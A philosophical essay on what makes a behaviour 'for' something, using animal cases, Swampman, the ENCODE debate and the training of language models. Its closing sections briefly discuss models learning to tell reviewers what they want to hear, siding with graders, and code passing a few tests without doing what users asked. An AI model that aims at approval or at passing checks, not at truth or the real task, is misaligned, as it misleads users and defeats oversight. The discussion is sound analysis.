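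The team had expected insects in towns, where shiny cars are common, to have evolved some resistance to polarising surfaces, but found little difference between places with no cars and places with hundreds. They suggest that the traps may be too weak to drive selection, that selection may already have happened, or that dragonflies may also check other cues, such as depth or smell. If other cues matter, a female may inspect a shiny surface and fly on, and counting only landings would miss that success.

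A species may also evolve in response to a changed environment. If roads killed enough eggs for long enough, selection could favour mayflies that check for some further sign of water, and this checking would then have its own function. Such evolution need not improve the behaviour. Thakur and Peichel (2026), in *How ecology can trap evolution under climate change*, use "Decoy" for cases where disrupted cues steer evolution towards a false optimum.

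### A task that belongs to a parasite

Praying mantises also end up on asphalt, and we have to ask whose task has failed when they do. Some carry hairworms, parasites that must get into water to breed. An infected mantis is drawn to horizontally polarised light and jumps into ponds and streams, which lets the worm breed.

Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, measured light reflected from 30 bodies of water in Japan. The average degree of polarisation was 38% for permanent water and 13% for temporary water. The worm needs permanent water, so strongly polarised light is a useful cue. Asphalt averaged 30%. Where the team could compare mantises on asphalt with those in trees, over 80% of the first group carried worms, against fewer than 20% of the second. In a greenhouse test, infected mantises also walked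 on asphalt more often than on cement, which polarised light less.

Walking to water is a disorder if we judge it by the mantis's own history. Nothing suggests that mantises ever gained by it, and an infected mantis would be no better off if it found a pond. If we go by the worm's history instead, the walk's task is to bring the worm to lasting water. When the walk ends on a road, a sound mechanism has failed at that task because the environment has changed. Withrington mentions a similar case in which a fungus makes male cicadas give the female's mating signal, so that other males come close and catch the infection. We therefore have to identify the organism whose success kept the behaviour going before we can sort a failure.

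### Rats that go on pressing

Animals can sometimes learn to escape an evolutionary trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) discusses several ways this could happen, including habituation and the reversal of earlier learning. But past learning can keep a behaviour going after the animal has lost interest in its outcome.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson demonstrated the difference in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free, whatever they did. They then followed one of the two foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill, until the rats refused to eat it. When they returned the rats to the lever, they delivered no pellets. Rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had come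 to dislike the free food.

No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing brought a food they now disliked. They must have combined their new dislike with what they had learned earlier, that pressing brought this particular food. Every rat had been ill, so illness alone can't explain why one group pressed less.

Adams reported in 1982 that longer training can make rats keep pressing a lever after its food reward has become unpleasant. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after this change, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats with no reason to dislike the food. Psychologists call the first group's pressing *goal-directed* and the second group's *habitual*. A habitual press depends on the sight of the lever and on past rewards, but little on the food's present value.

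Devaluation therefore tests what controls a behaviour now, whereas the behaviour's task depends on what stabilised it. Pellets stabilised pressing in both groups, so on the historical account both groups press to get pellets. The groups differ in whether they keep pressing when they no longer want pellets. From the record of rewards alone, we could identify the task but could not predict which rats would stop, unless we already knew the effects of long training.

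Whether the habitual rat is failing depends on how its task is described. On the narrow description, it would succeed if the lever still worked, because each press would bring a pellet. If the task is to get food worth eating, the press fails, because the rat leaves the pellet uneaten. But the pellets were never harmful. The experimenters caused the illness with an injection, which misled the rat's food-avoidance learning. A rat that stops pressing has learned, falsely, that the pellets cause illness, and has adjusted sensibly to that.

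### Pigeons and accidental rewards

Rewards can also follow a movement that did nothing to produce them. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner put eight hungry pigeons in a box that gave them food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the box, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner proposed that each bird had happened to be making some movement when food arrived, and that the food strengthened the movement, so the bird was more likely to be making it when food next came.

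A behaviour's task is an outcome that it produced and that helped to keep it going. If Skinner was right, the bird's turning has a history of reinforcement much like that of a lever press, but the turns did not produce the food, because the clock would have delivered it anyway. Nothing that the turning did produce explains why it lasted, so it has no task, and a turn that no food follows has not failed. The bird's capacity to learn does have a task, roughly that of finding out which movements bring rewards, but a run of coincidences led the bird to learn one that doesn't.

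Anyone who thinks a bird's expectations determine its tasks will disagree, since the pigeon may turn as if turning produced food. On that view, every meal would be a success by luck, and the task would depend on expectations that Skinner's observations of the pigeon's movements can't establish.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag cast doubt on the explanation itself in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971). They repeated the procedure with food every 12 seconds and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Soon after a meal, the birds did various things, such as turning or pacing. As the next meal approached, nearly all of them began to peck. Accidental rewards should have produced different habits in different birds, depending on what each was doing when food arrived. Early in the experiment, the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived, but they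 later pecked instead. If food simply strengthened whatever came just before it, the birds should have kept putting their heads in the feeder.

Pigeons eat grain by pecking, and the approach of food seems to trigger pecking without the help of coincidence. David and Harriet Williams had already found strong evidence for this in 1969. They lit a small disc for a few seconds before giving a pigeon grain, but withheld the grain whenever the bird pecked the disc. The birds kept pecking it and lost many meals as a result. Food rewards can't explain why this pecking persisted. Pecking is for picking up grain because that is what it did for the pigeons' ancestors, and the lit disc triggered it where there was no grain to pick up.

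## Cases without a history, and accounts that do without one

If a peck is for picking up grain because pecking fed earlier pigeons, then the behaviour of a creature without a past isn't for anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a creature in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

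Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise friends he has never met, and Davidson denied that he has any thoughts or means anything by his words. Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal past. She had told a similar story in 1984, about an accidental double of the reader, to make a point about the lack of an evolutionary past. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but it doesn't descend from hearts that kept anyone alive, so by the selected-effect definition it is not for pumping. If content depends on function, as teleosemantics holds, nothing in Swampman's brain represents anything either.

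### Accepting the result or setting it aside

Millikan accepts both conclusions. No part of Swampman's brain is an adaptation for forming beliefs, so there is no correct or incorrect way to use it. Millikan writes that if the brain made good soup, making soup would be as much its function as thinking.

Millikan also denies that human psychology covers Swampman. A *real kind*, in Millikan's sense, is a group whose members are alike for some good reason, so that we can learn about most of them from a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Swampman and Davidson are also alike for a good reason, because they have the same inner structure, so we could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But no such reason connects Swampman with the rest of us.

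Dretske tried to make the result easier to accept with a story about a car, which Dan Ryder retells in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*. A whirlwind happens to assemble an exact duplicate of Dretske's Toyota. The needle on its dashboard moves with the petrol level, but Dretske expects us to agree that the needle does not have the function of indicating that level. Many people will agree about the car but not about Swampman, perhaps because they expect a car to get its purposes from whoever built it.

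Papineau used to say that a good theory may justify rejecting our intuitions about Swampman. *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* describes what changed his mind. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. It would clearly be wrong. Papineau first thought he could answer that swamp people might be conscious even without beliefs. But most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. They object to killing people because people make plans and form relationships, which Swampman can't do if he represents nothing.

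Papineau now argues that the Swampman story is irrelevant to teleosemantics. Like Millikan, he compares the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert would gladly drink some other clear, tasteless liquid, but that is no evidence against the discovery. Teleosemantics is likewise a claim about which states play the role of beliefs in the actual world. We may care about the role, and so refuse to eat Swampman, without giving up that claim. Papineau concedes that real swamp people would threaten the theory, and that enough of them would refute it.

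Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, replies that there have been real cases. A mutation must have given some animal the first inner state that responded to something in its surroundings and set off useful behaviour. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way. On the historical account, the state has a function in the offspring but not in the parent. Peters is right that such animals existed, since every trait that selection has favoured had a first owner. This result is acceptable if we are asking only about tasks. The parent's first escape from danger was a lucky accident, and it helps to explain why later escapes were not. It is harder to believe that the offspring saw the danger and the parent did not. Papineau (2022) has since argued that a history of selection is built into the kind *mental representation*.

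Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, imagines a version of the Swampman case in which the lightning spares Davidson. Scientists in one laboratory study Davidson and scientists in another study Swampman, without knowing which man they have. Both teams try to explain how their man remembers things and finds his way about. Richmond argues that their explanations would be equally successful, so explanations of this kind don't depend on a history of selection. Scientists reason similarly when they disable part of an animal's brain, find that the animal performs a task as well as before, and conclude that it wasn't using that part for the task.

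This is a better argument than the appeal to intuition, because it doesn't assume that Swampman has thoughts. But if each man walks to the wrong door, both teams will record an error, since they will judge both men by the standard they use for people in general. Defenders of the historical account can explain why this standard is right for Davidson, and they will say that the scientists have merely borrowed it for Swampman.

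### After the first few minutes

Shea accepts that Swampman has no task functions at the moment he appears, because nothing he does has yet had any consequences. But he soon begins to acquire them. His breathing keeps him alive, and if a door sticks, he learns to push it harder. Once pushing harder has opened a few doors, its function is to open doors. On theories that recognise only evolutionary functions, nothing Swampman did would ever have a function, however long he lived.

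Shea's answer shortens the strange period but does not remove it. If Swampman catches a ball in his first second, the catch is neither a success nor a failure, though the same movement a week later might be a success. Richmond notes that a critic can always imagine Swampman being studied in the laboratory sooner. Whether this matters depends on what the notion of a task is for. Shea wants to explain why a system keeps producing certain outcomes, and in his first second Swampman has not yet kept producing any.

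### Optimised, or only as if

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, defends a version of teleosemantics that need not mention evolution. *Teleosemantics!* states that a symbol means whatever someone or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two readings of "optimised". A thing is *historically optimised* if something, such as natural selection, a person or a training algorithm, actually shaped it. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict its features well by supposing that something shaped it, whether or not anything did. Swampman's thoughts fit the world remarkably well, so on the structural reading they have meaning from the start.

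The structural reading also gives meaning to things that most people would call meaningless. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas will briefly form the shape "1+1=2". The hypothesis that gas carries messages predicts gas in general very badly, but it predicts this patch at this moment very well. Demski concludes that we can either require a real history and deny meaning to both the gas and Swampman, or drop the requirement and grant meaning to both. A commenter, James Diacoumis, proposes separating the two cases on the grounds that Swampman's brain contains producers and consumers of signals, while the gas has neither.

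In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John try to define precisely what it is for something to look optimised. A thing is well modelled as optimised for an objective if the shortest computer program that generates a full description of it searches for whatever maximises that objective within certain constraints, and is much shorter than any program that works otherwise. Driftwood that happens to wash up in a pile and fit together into a sphere would qualify, as would Swampman's heart. The weights of a network trained to play Go probably qualify too, because we could describe much of what is in them by giving the network's design and training loss.

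However, this may not tell us *which* objective. Ramana and Steve both expect that several programs with different objectives could be about equally short. Consider a swamp frog, a chance duplicate of a real one. "Maximise small dark moving things caught" predicts its snaps at least as well as "maximise food caught", and it also predicts the snaps at pellets. So if we look only at the snapping, the best description counts the pellets as successes. A defender could reasonably reply that we should describe the whole frog, and that "food" fits its gut as well as its tongue. But "survive" and "leave offspring" fit the whole frog too.

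The same difficulty arises for thoughts. Ryder supposes that one of Swampman's internal models fits beeches and elms equally well. If Davidson had the model, we could find out which trees it came from, and so which trees he was wrong about. Swampman's model has no such history, so Ryder allows him only a "pragmatic" content, which we assign because it helps us describe what he does.

Millikan argues that we cannot settle the matter by asking what Swampman would recognise in various situations, because the answer depends on which situations we allow. In good light, Swampman would take Davidson's wife for his own, but in a dim garden he would also mistake her sister for her, and he might fail to know her in disguise. To exclude the garden and the disguise, we need to know what conditions are normal for him, and he has not been in any conditions before.

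### Four ways to define a function without ancestors

The philosopher Rosa Cao observes that psychologists and neuroscientists freely describe brain states as representations without explicitly mentioning evolution. Perhaps, then, functions in general depend on present facts rather than on history.

Cummins's causal-role account, set out in *Functional Analysis* (1975), fits this practice best. It starts from some capacity of a system and an analysis of how the system manages it. Relative to that analysis, a part has the function of doing F if

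1. the part is able to do F in the system, and
2. the analysis adequately explains the capacity, partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

A surgeon could work out the functions of Swampman's organs in this way, much as Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to Millikan's objection about hearts that can't pump. Davies thinks biology does not need the notion of malfunction. Others say that a part functions abnormally when what it does is statistically unusual. But if pollution blinded most frogs, their eyes would still be defective even though blindness would be usual.

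John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking account in *Functions* (1987), on which a trait has a function when it gives its owner a *propensity* that makes survival more likely. A propensity can exist without ever being exercised, as a glass can be fragile and never break. On this account, a new trait produced by a useful mutation has a function even in the first animal to have it, as soon as it improves that animal's prospects. The account also lets a function explain why an animal survives, whereas on the historical definition a trait has a function only if it has already helped.

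A trait improves survival only in some surroundings, so Bigelow and Pargetter have to say which ones count, and they choose the creature's natural habitat. When Dretske's southern bacterium swims south in the North Atlantic, we want to say its swimming is still for reaching safety. That requires treating southern waters as its natural habitat, and the obvious reason to do so is that its ancestors lived there.

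Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno start from the fact that organisms continually rebuild themselves. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), they say that a trait has a function if

1. it helps to maintain the organisation of a system,
2. that organisation in turn helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
3. the system has different parts that contribute in different ways.

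A heart moves blood to the cells of the body, and those cells keep the heart alive. The thumping sound plays no part in this loop. A candle flame also maintains itself, by melting and drawing up its own fuel, but it lacks the variety of parts that the third condition requires. Swampman's heart meets all three conditions once his blood is circulating, and we can say it is still there because it pumps, as Wright wanted.

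Sperm are a difficult case for this account because they do nothing to maintain the man who produces them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno later answered that the self-maintaining system can include both parents and their offspring. This gives sperm a function, but the account was attractive for Swampman because it relied only on facts about the present organism, and it now has to rely on more than those.

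The fourth approach defines a function as a contribution to a goal. Christopher Boorse defended it in *Wright on Functions* (1976), and holds that physiologists are concerned with an organism's survival and reproduction. In his later work on health, a part's normal function is its typical contribution to these goals among members of the same species, sex and age group. In *A Unified Mechanistic Account of Teleological Functions for Psychology and Neuroscience* (2017), Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable contribution to a goal of organisms in a population. These goals include survival, inclusive fitness and whatever else creatures with minds aim at.

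This approach handles artefacts and human projects well. A contraceptive pill has a function even though it reduces the number of offspring. The approach also allows a broken heart to have the function of pumping, because other hearts in the population do pump. But Swampman belongs to no population. Millikan makes the same complaint about words like "tall" and "strong", which compare people with others of their group, so that Swampman is neither tall nor short. A defender could compare him with human beings, but would need a reason to choose them. The account must also explain why survival is a goal. If it is a goal because animals reach it by adjusting to obstacles, then stopping at T was a goal for Shea's accidental machine even when there was no power source at T.

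### How much human DNA has a function?

Biologists faced this disagreement in September 2012. ENCODE, a large international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* that it had assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. Newspapers announced the end of "junk DNA". Estimates based on natural selection put the functional share at around 8%.

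ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it coded for a defined product or showed a reproducible biochemical sign of activity, such as the cell copying it into RNA or a protein attaching to it. Activity in one of the 147 cell types studied was enough. This is often called a causal-role notion of function, but it is less demanding than Cummins's, which requires the part to help explain some capacity of the system. A protein can attach to a stretch of DNA without any further effect on the cell. In 2013, Dan Graur and colleagues, and separately W. Ford Doolittle, objected that ENCODE had counted effects without asking whether selection favoured them, a standard that would also make the heart's thump a function.

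The lower figures measure *constraint*. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but selection tends to remove harmful ones, so stretches where mutations do harm change less over time than stretches where they make no difference. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Chris Rands and colleagues looked for stretches with fewer insertions and deletions of DNA than chance would produce. They estimated that selection is preserving between 7.1% and 9.2% of the human genome, but that only 2.2% has been under constraint in both humans and mice since their lineages split. If they are right, much of our functional DNA has gained its function since the split, which fits a theory that counts recent selection.

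In 2023, the Zoonomia project, which compared the genomes of 240 mammal species, reported a slightly higher estimate, that at least 10.7% of the human genome has changed less than neutral DNA would have. Measuring constraint can also miss functional DNA. Some DNA may matter only for its length, as a spacer, and very recent or weak selection leaves little trace. But these gaps would have to be enormous to bring the figure near 80%.

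Neither figure directly measures what a stretch of DNA contributes today, which is what the propensity and organisational accounts depend on. One way to find out is to remove the stretch. In 2004, Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues deleted two long stretches of mouse DNA that contained no genes, about 2.3 million bases in all. The stretches contained over a thousand sequences that humans and rodents share, yet the mice grew, bred and lived as long as normal ones. The deletions may still have done harm too slight to detect in a laboratory, and selection over many generations can act on very small differences.

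Molecular biologists have made something like swamp DNA. Brendan Camellato and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had reversed a sequence of about 100,000 bases around a human gene and put the result into yeast and into mouse stem cells. Reversal destroys any evolved instructions in the sequence. The yeast still copied the reversed DNA into RNA in many places, so a cell can produce a lot of activity from DNA that has never been selected for anything. The mouse stem cells kept it silent. Their silencing of it is some reason not to dismiss all activity in mammals as noise, but it doesn't show what any particular activity is for.

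The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the word, but the choice of meaning has practical consequences. A doctor who finds a mutation in a patient wants to know whether it is likely to do harm, and learning that it lies in the active 80% of the genome is almost no help. About half of our DNA consists of sequences that have spread by copying themselves, or the remains of such sequences. Some may have been selected for copying themselves without doing anything for us, much as a hairworm benefits when its host mantis walks to water.

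### Systems that would have acted differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for goals by changing what actions lead to. On their definition, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

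Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left, with *q* = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. If the ice then changes too, so that *p* = 0.25, right becomes the better choice again.

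A further test distinguishes the mouse's goal from a means to it. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse will stop adjusting to changes in the ice if it wanted the right-hand square only for the cheese, but will go on adjusting if it wanted to be in that square for its own sake. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such tests will correctly identify the decisions in a system and the outcomes those decisions serve. One assumption is that the agent always makes the best choice available, which is not true of real mice.

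The test does not fully do without history, because its answer often depends on whether we include the process that made the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of a program trained by reward. In general, its fixed weights will not adapt to new consequences, but training it in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

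Where we draw the line matters less for systems that can learn or reason. If you tell Swampman that a door now opens inwards, he will pull where he would have pushed, although he has no history. A language model's weights don't usually change after training, but if you tell a capable model in its instructions that a familiar command now deletes files, it will usually stop using that command to copy them. The test then shows which outcomes the system will adjust its behaviour to bring about, and these may differ from the outcomes its training rewarded.

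The definition also differs from the historical account when it includes the maker. The historical account is about which outcomes actually kept a behaviour going, whereas Kenton and colleagues consider what the maker would have produced if the outcomes had been different. Suppose lightning assembles a perfect thermostat in the swamp, next to a working heater. The lightning would have assembled the same device next to a cooler, so by their definition the thermostat is not an agent, even if we count the lightning as part of the system.

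## What training makes a language model's answers for

A language model, a neural network that produces text, answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland then officially moves its capital to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". For a short while, few people have heard the news, and most would still write that the capital is Warsaw.

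The answer now fails if its task is to state the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to continue a text as people probably would. Williams follows Shea in using history to decide between the two, and asks which outcome the model's training stabilised. Most chatbots have been through at least two kinds of training, which lead to different answers to that question.

### Learning to continue a text

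The first kind is *pretraining*. Software cuts a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It shows the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable in that context. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Suppose the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" a probability of 0.02. The loss is about 0.11 if the passage continues with "Warsaw" and about 3.9 if it continues with "Kraków".

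This calculation depends only on the text. Suppose that 100 training passages name the capital of Poland in the same context, 95 of them as Warsaw and five as Kraków. The average loss is lowest when the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.95 and Kraków 0.05, whichever city is the capital. Williams therefore concludes that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. Many of these are true because people often write the truth, but training does not penalise a likely continuation for being false. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* true continuations but selection *for* probable ones. By this standard, "Warsaw" would still be a success after the capital had moved.

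The loss scores the probabilities, not the word the model produces. If a program picks words at random according to the probabilities above, the model will answer "Kraków" one time in twenty, and its forecast will be just as good then. Williams counts naming the most likely word as success, which is simpler and gives the same verdict on "Warsaw".

### Learning from people's judgements

Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Reviewers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate how people would rate a response. The language model then produces more responses, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

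The developers may ask reviewers to judge how helpful, honest and harmless a response is. Before the move, a reviewer who saw the answer "Kraków" would have marked it down for being false, and its falsity would be part of why the model became less likely to give it. Williams argues that such feedback can stabilise answers because they are true, or apt in some other way, whereas pretraining stabilises them only because they are probable. A model trained in both ways can therefore have the task of stating the capital, and after the move its answer "Warsaw" fails. In the terms used earlier for animals, the environment has changed, while the model still works as it did when the answer was right.

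Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion while asking whether anything inside a language model can be about the world. The final version (2026) sets two conditions for this. An internal state must carry information about something, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think text makes the first condition easy to meet because the people who wrote it were responding to the world, though often indirectly. They rely mainly on the later training to meet the second.

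Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplest example is *direct preference optimisation*, which uses no reward model. Judges rank pairs of answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain, and training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. Internal states that help the model answer truthfully persist because they help it do so, and this can be their function even if the model still gets many answers wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the argument covers only subjects on which the judges attended to accuracy.

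They also imagine two models with identical weights, one that had both kinds of training and one that had only pretraining and reached those weights by chance. On Williams's account, both would answer "Warsaw" after the move, but only the first would have failed. Similarly, the matching flashes of two fireflies can be for different things.

### Is a short final stage enough?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it implausible that a "relatively marginal procedure" could decide whether a model's internal states are about anything. Most of what these models can do comes from pretraining. GPT-3, for example, did better on a range of language tasks than earlier models that had been fine-tuned for them.

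Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model's standard of success need not come from whatever makes the model impressive. They are right, at least about tasks. A rat uses many evolved mechanisms to press a lever, but a fairly short series of food pellets is enough to make getting food the purpose of the pressing.

Grindrod's objection is harder to meet when applied to a single answer. After pretraining, the model probably already said "Warsaw" almost every time. Selection needs variation, so if both responses in a pair say "Warsaw" and differ only in tone, the reviewer's preference can't favour "Warsaw" over another city. Direct preference optimisation compares the probabilities of two whole responses, so any opening words they share cancel out. Human feedback may therefore have had no effect on this answer, in which case its causal history would include only training to predict text.

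The best reply to the objection that no reviewer ever saw a question about Poland is that feedback acted on a broader disposition. A model fresh from pretraining may follow "What is the capital of Poland?" with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Feedback favours answering, and it favours true answers wherever the model's responses vary. "Warsaw" then belongs to a disposition that persisted because its answers were true. In the same way, a frog's snap at an unfamiliar kind of beetle is for getting food. But this reply assumes that feedback shaped whatever the model uses to answer the question about Poland. If the model recalls each capital separately, and feedback changed only how it presents its answers, the case for saying that "Warsaw" has the task of being true is much weaker.

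Grindrod looks for the source of meaning outside the model, in the history of the words. On Millikan's view, people keep using a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer. The function of a statement, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief. Grindrod argues that a language model's words belong to this history because pretraining makes the model sensitive to what led people to use those words in the past. An ant that happens to trace a word in the sand has no such connection to the word's history.

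If Grindrod is right, the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would become false if the capital moved, however the model was trained. This is a claim about what the sentence means, and it leaves open what the model's answer is for. A purely pretrained model could produce a false sentence and still succeed at the task it was trained for, much as a frog's signal can be correct even when its snap misses.

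### Keeping track of the world in order to predict

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a model has functions as soon as training reduces its loss. Arrangements of weights that lower the loss tend to last, so an arrangement has the function of doing whatever it did to lower the loss. Unlike mutations, the changes training makes are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, and it doesn't matter on Shea's account either.

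"Lower the loss" is too general to describe a task usefully. It fits every part of the network, just as "enhance fitness" fits every trait of the polar bear. We need to know how the part that produces "Warsaw" lowered the loss. It may have stored which words tend to follow which. Or it may have kept something like a record of which city is Poland's capital, because such a record helps to predict many different sentences.

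Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pretraining sometimes favours the second method. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so working out the situation and predicting the words from it can be more efficient than memorising the words. Williams accepts that this is possible, and gives the example of a text by someone who is bad at geography. A model might start from the correct capital and then change its answer to match the mistakes such a writer would make.

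The clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a separate program could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played just as well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues altered the internal activity so that it recorded one player's piece as the other's, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

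So predicting text can lead a model to keep track of something that the text never describes. But Othello has no equivalent of the move to Kraków, because the list of moves completely determines the board, so the board can't change while the text stays the same. The experiments show that the model computed the board from the moves, but they can't show what a model does when the writing about the world doesn't match it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and claim much less for ordinary text.

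On the other side, Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words don't refer to anything. A model could learn to continue texts in this language very well, so learning to predict text does not in itself require any connection with the world. That is right, but a model trained on text about real places may still use facts about them, since keeping track of the facts behind a text may be the best way to predict it.

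Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's *proximate* function, prediction, from *ultimate* functions that it achieves by predicting, such as describing the world accurately. This suits a model that has learned from human feedback, because it makes true statements by producing one token after another. For pretraining, the distinction seems to reverse means and ends. If an internal record of capitals persisted during pretraining, it was because the record improved the predictions. The record's task is then to match the real capitals, while the answer's task is to be probable. After the capital moves to Kraków, the record is wrong, but the answer still succeeds because it is still probable.

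They also suggest that a prompt can set a new task without any change to the weights. If someone types "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Poland:", the examples imply that a correct continuation must name the real capital. But the examples did not result from anything the model did, so nothing has yet stabilised its way of continuing the list. On the historical account, they look more like a trigger for an existing disposition than a source of a new task.

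### Truth, approval and the answer key

Reviewers can reward only what seems true to them, so when their beliefs differ from the facts, they reward answers that match their beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the later stage of training as teaching models "to tell people what they want to hear". Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków just before this stage, and the reviewers haven't heard. They will prefer "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków", the correct answer.

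The truth of an answer can help to cause approval, rather than merely accompanying it as a heart's thump accompanies its pumping. Reviewers normally believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, so the fact helped to cause the reward by way of their belief. This is a reason to doubt that there was selection for approval and only selection of truth. Saying that an answer was selected to win approval is also nearly as uninformative as saying that a trait was selected to enhance fitness, since almost everything that feedback favoured won approval somehow. "Warsaw" may have won it by agreeing with what the reviewer had learned from an atlas, while another answer may have won it with a confident tone or by repeating the user's opinion.

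Williams's argument therefore shows that truth can be one of the causes that stabilise an answer. It doesn't show that truth sets the standard of success, and Shea's own test gives some reason to doubt that it does. We can explain the reward directly by the reviewers' accepting the answer, but to explain it by the answer's truth we have to add that reviewers can usually recognise the truth. If that difference decides what counts as success, "Warsaw" still succeeds after the move for as long as reviewers would accept it.

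A defender of Williams could reply that reviewers who look things up are a means of detecting truth, much as the frog's gut is a means of getting nourishment from a fly. If reviewers check the facts, their approval depends closely on whether an answer is true, and "state the capital" is a fair description of the task. If they can't check, as with a long technical argument outside their expertise, the training history supports only the description "convince the reviewer". So a single model's answers may have different success conditions on different subjects. Which standard a trained model now acts on is a separate question, which researchers have investigated through experiments on models that side with the grader.

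The reward model, which supplies the scores used to change the weights, may have learned a rough substitute for the reviewers' preferences. If it gives longer answers higher scores, training will favour length even where the reviewers would have preferred a short answer. Training directly reinforces answers that score high, so truth matters only so far as the reviewers responded to it and the reward model learned to imitate them.

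Developers also train models with automatic checks, such as a program that compares the model's answer with a stored one or runs tests on code the model has written. Suppose the stored answer is "Warsaw". Someone entered it because Warsaw was the capital, so that fact is again part of what causes the reward. A reviewer may hear about the move, but the stored answer will stay the same until someone edits it. A crude program might also reject "Warszawa", the city's Polish name, although it is correct. If the task is to match the stored answer, "Warsaw" still succeeds after the move, while "Kraków" and "Warszawa" fail.

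For code, the corresponding choice is between passing the tests and doing what the user asked. How much these can differ depends on the check. When a program verifies every step of a formal proof, a proof that passes almost certainly proves the stated theorem, though that theorem may not be the one the user had in mind. A large program checked by only a few tests can much more easily pass without doing what the user asked.

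### What the designers wanted

A company that offers a chatbot as a source of facts wants it to name the actual capital, whatever the training rewarded. Shea's definition of a task function allows for this, because a designer's intention can take the place of a history of stabilisation. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, goes further, arguing that intentions are the better basis for saying what the parts of an AI system represent. It proposes that a system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its only training was to predict text, and it fails if it answers "Warsaw" after the move.

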